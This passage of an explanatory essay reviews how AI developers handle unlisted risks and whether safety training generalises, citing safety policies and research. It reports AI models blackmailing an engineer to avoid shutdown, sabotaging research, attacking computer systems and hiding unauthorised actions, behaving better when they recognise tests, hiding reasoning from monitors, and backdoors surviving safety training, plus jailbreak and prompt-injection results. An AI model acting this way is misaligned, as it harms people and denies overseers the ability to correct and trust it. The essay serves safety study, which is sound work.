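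The first half of this argument is disputed. One objection is that trying to seize extreme power has drawbacks, and an AI might do better by working on its goal directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AI could take power easily, and that it might do so while also working on its goal directly. Another objection is that an AI may have no single overall goal, only a collection of habits suited to different situations. They reply that the habits training selected for their usefulness could still include seeking power. They consider the danger credible but not proven.

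They say that whether the two risks trade off depends on the alignment technique and the circumstances, though they think many current techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely.

A method that reduces one risk may be worth using even if it raises another. Suppose a training method cuts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 3 per cent to 6 per cent (these figures are invented). The total falls from about 13 per cent to about 8 per cent, so the method is worth using. If the chance of a misuse catastrophe rose to 12 per cent instead, the total would be about 14 per cent, and the method would increase the overall risk. A team responsible only for misalignment would see the same improvement in both cases.

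One reply is that developers can choose what they align a model to. An AI that does whatever its user says is easy to misuse, but a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, and it still does what the developer intended. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that, in principle, alignment need not increase misuse. But refusals offer no protection against a malicious developer, and little against someone who steals the model and retrains it.

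They also recommend robustness, control methods and, above all, good governance, none of which depends on making the AI more obedient. Control methods limit the damage an AI can do, whatever its goals. If an AI has no access to a laboratory's equipment, it can't make a pathogen there, whether a malicious user directs it to or it acts on its own. The safeguards that work across both areas are therefore also among the least likely to reduce one risk by increasing the other.

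### What happens to a risk that is not on the list?

Day-to-day decisions about releasing models depend more on lists of named risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers with published safety policies and lists capability thresholds among the elements those policies share. Three of the best-known policies are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025). Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models.

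| | Risks with their own threshold or named in the text |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types of these weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
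| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

Google DeepMind's framework puts into practice the misuse plan that Shah and colleagues describe. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe risk. This reasoning holds only for the scenarios the company has analysed, so a model that was harmless in all four domains but dangerous in a fifth would still count as acceptable.

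The company does have ways to catch such a case. It keeps looking for other domains where severe risks might arise, and it added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025. It also has safety practices outside the framework. Some safeguards also cover more than the risk that prompted them. For example, Google DeepMind notes that protecting a model from theft generally helps against both misuse and misalignment. Preventing theft also keeps thieves from using the model for purposes the framework doesn't list.

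Anthropic deliberately concentrates on a few risks. In its February report, it argues that this is a better way to develop robust safeguards than spreading its effort across many more risks, and that these safeguards often partly carry over to other risks. It chooses risks that are highly likely, could do great damage, and are clearly made worse by AI. It also considers whether work on one risk would help with others, and gives more weight to prevention where early warnings are unlikely. Experiments are needed to establish whether safeguards do carry over.

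Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not list cyberattacks among the risks it covers. In April 2026 the company decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of its hacking skills, and gave it to selected partners to use for defence. Yet Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company recognised the danger and acted on it, but the policy would not have required it to.

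Four months later, cyberattacks still had no threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the August report, calls cyberattacks the biggest single source of change in a document that has no chapter on them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but finds it odd to exclude them. The exclusion is harder to explain because Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations among four priority risks in a framework it has proposed for legislation.

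Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so slow revision does not explain the omission. It still listed the July version as current in early December. Anthropic has also never presented the policy as complete. It explains that it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, and outside groups tested Mythos Preview for all four risks named in the EU Code, including cyberattacks.

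Listing a risk does not guarantee a working safeguard, either. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the automatic filters it uses against chemical and biological weapons, had a gap for eleven months without anyone at the company noticing. Anthropic's current policy also promises less than earlier ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

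OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for a main list of risks and has a middle category for risks that don't yet qualify. To join the main list, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, significantly different from what was possible before, and either too sudden or too permanent to remedy afterwards. Risks that fall short of these criteria but might cause severe harm can become "research categories", such as AI that copies itself without permission and AI that undermines its own safeguards. The company develops threat models and tests for these. If a risk is in neither group, the framework requires no safeguards against it, although OpenAI's general usage rules may still cover it.

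It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable before setting a threshold for it, since only a test can show whether a model has crossed the threshold. But the least understood risks are usually the hardest to measure, so they are likely to be added to the main list late. Once a risk is on the list, the company has a set procedure for it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the "critical" level, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. Both companies held back a model over the same danger, but OpenAI was applying its list while Anthropic used its discretion.

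The EU Code is the only one of the four that places an external requirement on companies to search for unlisted risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must assess the four named risks and list other risks that their models could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave, how people will use it, and experience with similar models. If a company concludes that one of these other risks is "systemic", meaning roughly that the harm could spread widely, it must analyse that risk and decide whether it is acceptable, as it would for a named one.

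An unlisted risk can be added to the list this way, but a company still has to think of it and makes the first judgement about whether it is systemic. The broad headings may help as guide words help a HAZOP team, by prompting people to consider fundamental rights when they might otherwise have thought only of weapons. For risks that everybody misses, the Code relies on companies to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, so somebody may already have been harmed by the time the risk is discovered.

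The AI Risk Repository, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a much longer list meant to bring together risks from existing classifications. It began in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents and has since grown to more than 1,600. The researchers sorted them into seven domains, such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, and 23 narrower subdomains. They later added a 24th subdomain for risks from interactions between AI systems.

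They also sorted each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. This second system can be used to approximate Google DeepMind's areas. Intentional harm by humans is mostly misuse, intentional harm by AI is mostly misalignment, and unintentional harm by AI is mostly mistakes. Structural risks are harder to find this way because they have no single cause.

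On average, the documents compiled in the repository mentioned only 34 per cent of its 23 subdomains, and the most thorough mentioned about 70 per cent. Many of their writers never intended to cover everything, so these figures are not failure rates like those from studies of hazard analysis. Merging the lists fills many of the gaps, but the merged list will still omit any risk that nobody has written about. Anyone can suggest an addition, but adding a risk does not oblige anyone to act on it, because the repository sets no thresholds and has no authority over developers.

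## Do general safeguards work on AI failures that were not anticipated?

Anthropic expects the safeguards it develops for a few AI risks to work partly on others. Researchers can test this by training a model to avoid some failures and then checking it for different ones. In the experiments so far, training a model to do better on a single test has rarely improved its behaviour elsewhere, while training on broader material, such as explanations of good behaviour, has improved it more widely. But the researchers usually chose which other failures to check for, so the results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought of.

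### Attacks on image classifiers

Early experiments of this kind used image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich by making changes to the pixels that were too small for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures and train the classifier to label them correctly. To do this, they first have to list the kinds of alteration they will generate.

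In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on alterations that were not in their training, such as computer-generated fog and snow. Existing defences gave little protection.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) had more success with a broader target in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They trained classifiers to withstand any change that left a picture looking nearly the same to a person, using a neural network to estimate that similarity. Against five kinds of attack combined, their classifier was more than twice as accurate as the next best, although they had trained it on none of the five. Like the float cut-off at the invented fuel depot, this defence relied on something the attacks shared. They did not design it for attacks that visibly change the picture, such as a sticker on a road sign.

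### Disturbing a model from the inside

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) went a step further in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Latent adversarial training alters the activations instead of the input:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary input.
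2. At a chosen layer, a search finds the small change to the activations that would make the final output worst.
3. The developer trains the model to produce the right output despite that change.

In symbols, the training minimises the average, over many examples, of

max over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), where δ is no larger than ε

Here x is the input, y is the correct output, f is the layers before the change, g is the layers after it, and δ is the change, which must stay within a limit ε.

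The developer doesn't need an input that triggers the failure. This is useful if many different inputs cause failures by producing similar activations, because training against one disturbance inside the model could then protect it from all of them. Casper and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation, using attacks that they had kept out of training and backdoors, which are hidden faults that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method usually made models both more robust to new attacks and better at ordinary inputs.

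Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) developed a more targeted version for language models, in which the disturbance pushes the model towards a particular harmful response. It removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, and it outperformed an earlier defence against jailbreaks while using far less computing power. But the developer has to specify the harmful response, so this version protects against failures that the developer can already describe, even if their causes are unknown.

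Even that protection was incomplete. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack several defended models, including one with latent adversarial training. Automated attacks that used a single message had succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against these defences, but people who could spread a request over a conversation succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time.

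### Teaching a model why

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own models. In 2025 it published tests in which AI models from several developers worked as agents in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the behaviour of the Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. That training had been enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over to agents.

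The researchers measured misbehaviour in three dilemmas, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the training text could not have included them.

The researchers generated similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better.

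They then tried training data that looked less like the test. In the "difficult advice" data, a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI what to do, so the AI has no temptation of its own and no tools. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three dilemmas and the amount of training data in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
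|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Imitation dilemmas in which the AI declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitation dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the best imitation dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. On a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on imitation dilemmas did not reduce misalignment.

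Anthropic had already used imitation dilemmas to train two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of fix risky because the test stops being a reliable warning while most of the underlying problem remains.

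A third approach was to train on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behaved well, and none were written with blackmail in mind. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through a later stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

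It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using less similar situations. Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, no better than with the plain imitation dilemmas. The quality of the reasoning therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of situation.

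The advice was also closer to the test than it looks, because the users in these conversations could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, much as the AI could in the dilemmas. The researchers also compared many sets of data by their scores on the same three dilemmas, so they may have partly selected data that suited those dilemmas. The audit is better evidence, though it too covers a finite list of failures. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests miss. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

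### Does broader training carry over reliably?

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training in general "often generalizes poorly". The update reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. By then Anthropic had been using the methods from the earlier study for about a year, starting with Opus 4.5.

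The two accounts are compatible, because training that explains values can carry over to new situations much better than training that copies a test and still leave large gaps. Lindsey is explaining a research team's priorities, not reporting a controlled experiment. A few serious incidents show that the training has not covered everything, but they don't show how often models misbehave or how often they would have done so without the training.

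Examples of good behaviour do not determine what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A developer who supplies only the examples leaves the model's values partly to chance.

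Results can also vary between models. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its scores on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model also improved on subjects they had left out of training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Results were much weaker with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

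A monitor can stop a harmful action whether or not the model's training covered it. But many monitors read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same monitor may therefore catch less with each new model. Lindsey's team hopes to compensate by inspecting the models' activations directly.

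### Ten failures and automated researchers

Developers could also shorten the list of known failures much faster than before. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on mitigating ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented facts, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks.

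For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and compared results. Each method received a score from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests of the failure:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

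A model that improved from answering honestly 40 per cent of the time to 70 per cent would have closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. This kept them from concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the benefits mostly held up in open-ended audits and on larger models. The best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had worked on, though they had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

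These results don't establish that the gains reached failures outside the ten. The researchers designed the hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones in a new setting. For deception, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and they did not want to penalise a fix for one because it failed to fix the other. That makes sense for checking a fix, but it leaves open whether the fix would help with a kind of lying that wasn't on the list.

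When the agents had only one benchmark, their gains often did not carry over even to other tests of the same failure. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on the benchmark the team could see. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, and again almost none of the improvement carried over.

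Better scores on the visible benchmarks also stopped helping after a point. In the audits for deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, a method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The pattern was similar for prompt injection. This evidence covers only two failures and four methods for each, but it suggests that perfecting scores on listed failures may add little protection against unlisted ones.

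A fix can even cause an unlisted failure, which the score would not reveal. In the main experiments, the models became somewhat worse at following detailed instructions after treatment for each of the ten failures, though the drops were within the margin of error. In a later run, the agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version got 48 points, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted got about 22. Refusing more requests is a crude shared mitigation that stops many kinds of harm but makes the model less useful.

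The agents also came close to matching Anthropic's own alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But in this case the audit was the agent's target, so the score doesn't show whether the training generalized beyond the audit.

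Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an unsolved problem, since an agent can't improve its score on a benchmark that doesn't exist. Among other things, they suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a benchmark. This would let developers respond sooner, but someone would still have to discover the failure first.

### Do alignment techniques fail in the same conditions?

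A developer might hope that if one technique misses an unforeseen failure, another will catch it. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn that a common-cause failure could defeat several techniques at once. They compared seven:

- Human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI rates the answers according to written principles.
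- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter the activations linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains things and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

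For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions would create a "non-negligible chance" of failure.

| Condition | Techniques with a real chance of failing |
|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification; debate unclear |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
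| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
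| Alignment training carries over in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. Dung and Mai recommend more research on Scientist AI and amplification, perhaps with public money because companies may not accept the cost. They also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, since each is meant to work in most of the conditions where the other fails.

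The entries in the table are the researchers' judgements, based on the literature and on how each technique works. They did not measure how often any technique fails, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness might rarely fail together if the conditions that expose it are rare or if one of them usually works despite it. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. The table lists no problems with pretence or collusion for amplification, but the accompanying discussion says it may be prone to both. If it is, amplification has four weaknesses instead of two.

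Considering the conditions one at a time may also make the recommended combination look safer than it is. A model that only pretends to be aligned may be willing to collude. Debate would then fail because of the collusion, and representation engineering would fail because of the pretence, even though the table shows each covering the other's weakness.

Some experimental evidence supports the general worry. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who planted a backdoor in a language model and then applied three standard remedies: human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training. The backdoor could survive all three. Monitoring, which Dung and Mai left out of their comparison, might fail in different conditions. But *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that methods for monitoring and control will break down once people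 can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and that many of these methods will probably fail at about the same time.

### What would a fair test require?

Researchers usually use a held-out test, one that they keep out of training, to check whether a safeguard carries over to new cases. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but the researchers still had to think of the test. The ideas behind the test may also have shaped their choice of safeguard, as they did with the difficult advice.

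A fairer test would finalize the safeguards before other people look for failures. Researchers could train two copies of a model on equal budgets, one on a list of known failures and the other on broader material. Over the next year, they would collect failures that nobody had described when training ended and test both copies on them. If the broader training cost more, a longer list might have done just as well for the same money. The study of jailbreaks spread over a conversation came fairly close to this design because other researchers had built the defences before the attackers began, although the idea of such an attack was not new.

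Developers already publish some of the relevant data. Anthropic's *Alignment* page includes an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company saw during evaluations and its own use of Claude. Such reports, like Australia's figures on intrusions, omit incidents that nobody noticed.

The model also must not behave differently because it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model realised when it was being tested and behaved much better as a result. In a pre-release audit, Anthropic's researchers altered its activations to suppress this awareness. Sonnet 4.5 had also been trained on imitations of the blackmail dilemma, so both this training and its awareness of being tested could have lowered its score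 without making it safer elsewhere.

A fair test would also need many different kinds of failure. If a safeguard stopped eight out of ten kinds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all kinds it stops would run from about 44 to 97 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample. Testing a thousand examples of each kind would show more precisely how well the safeguard handles those ten, but would not make them more representative of other failures.

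Rare failures are even harder to detect. In the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model, each audit used 548 conversations. If a failure happened once in a million such conversations, it would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of appearing in an audit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, is trying to get around this problem. Its researchers want to follow what a model learns during training and use its internal structure to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, without ever having seen one. They would then train the model to reduce that probability. The plan is still a hope, and it would require someone to define a catastrophic failure and describe the inputs the model is likely to receive. If it worked, it could cover unknown ways of reaching a known kind of disaster, but the calculation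 would leave out any harm outside the definition.
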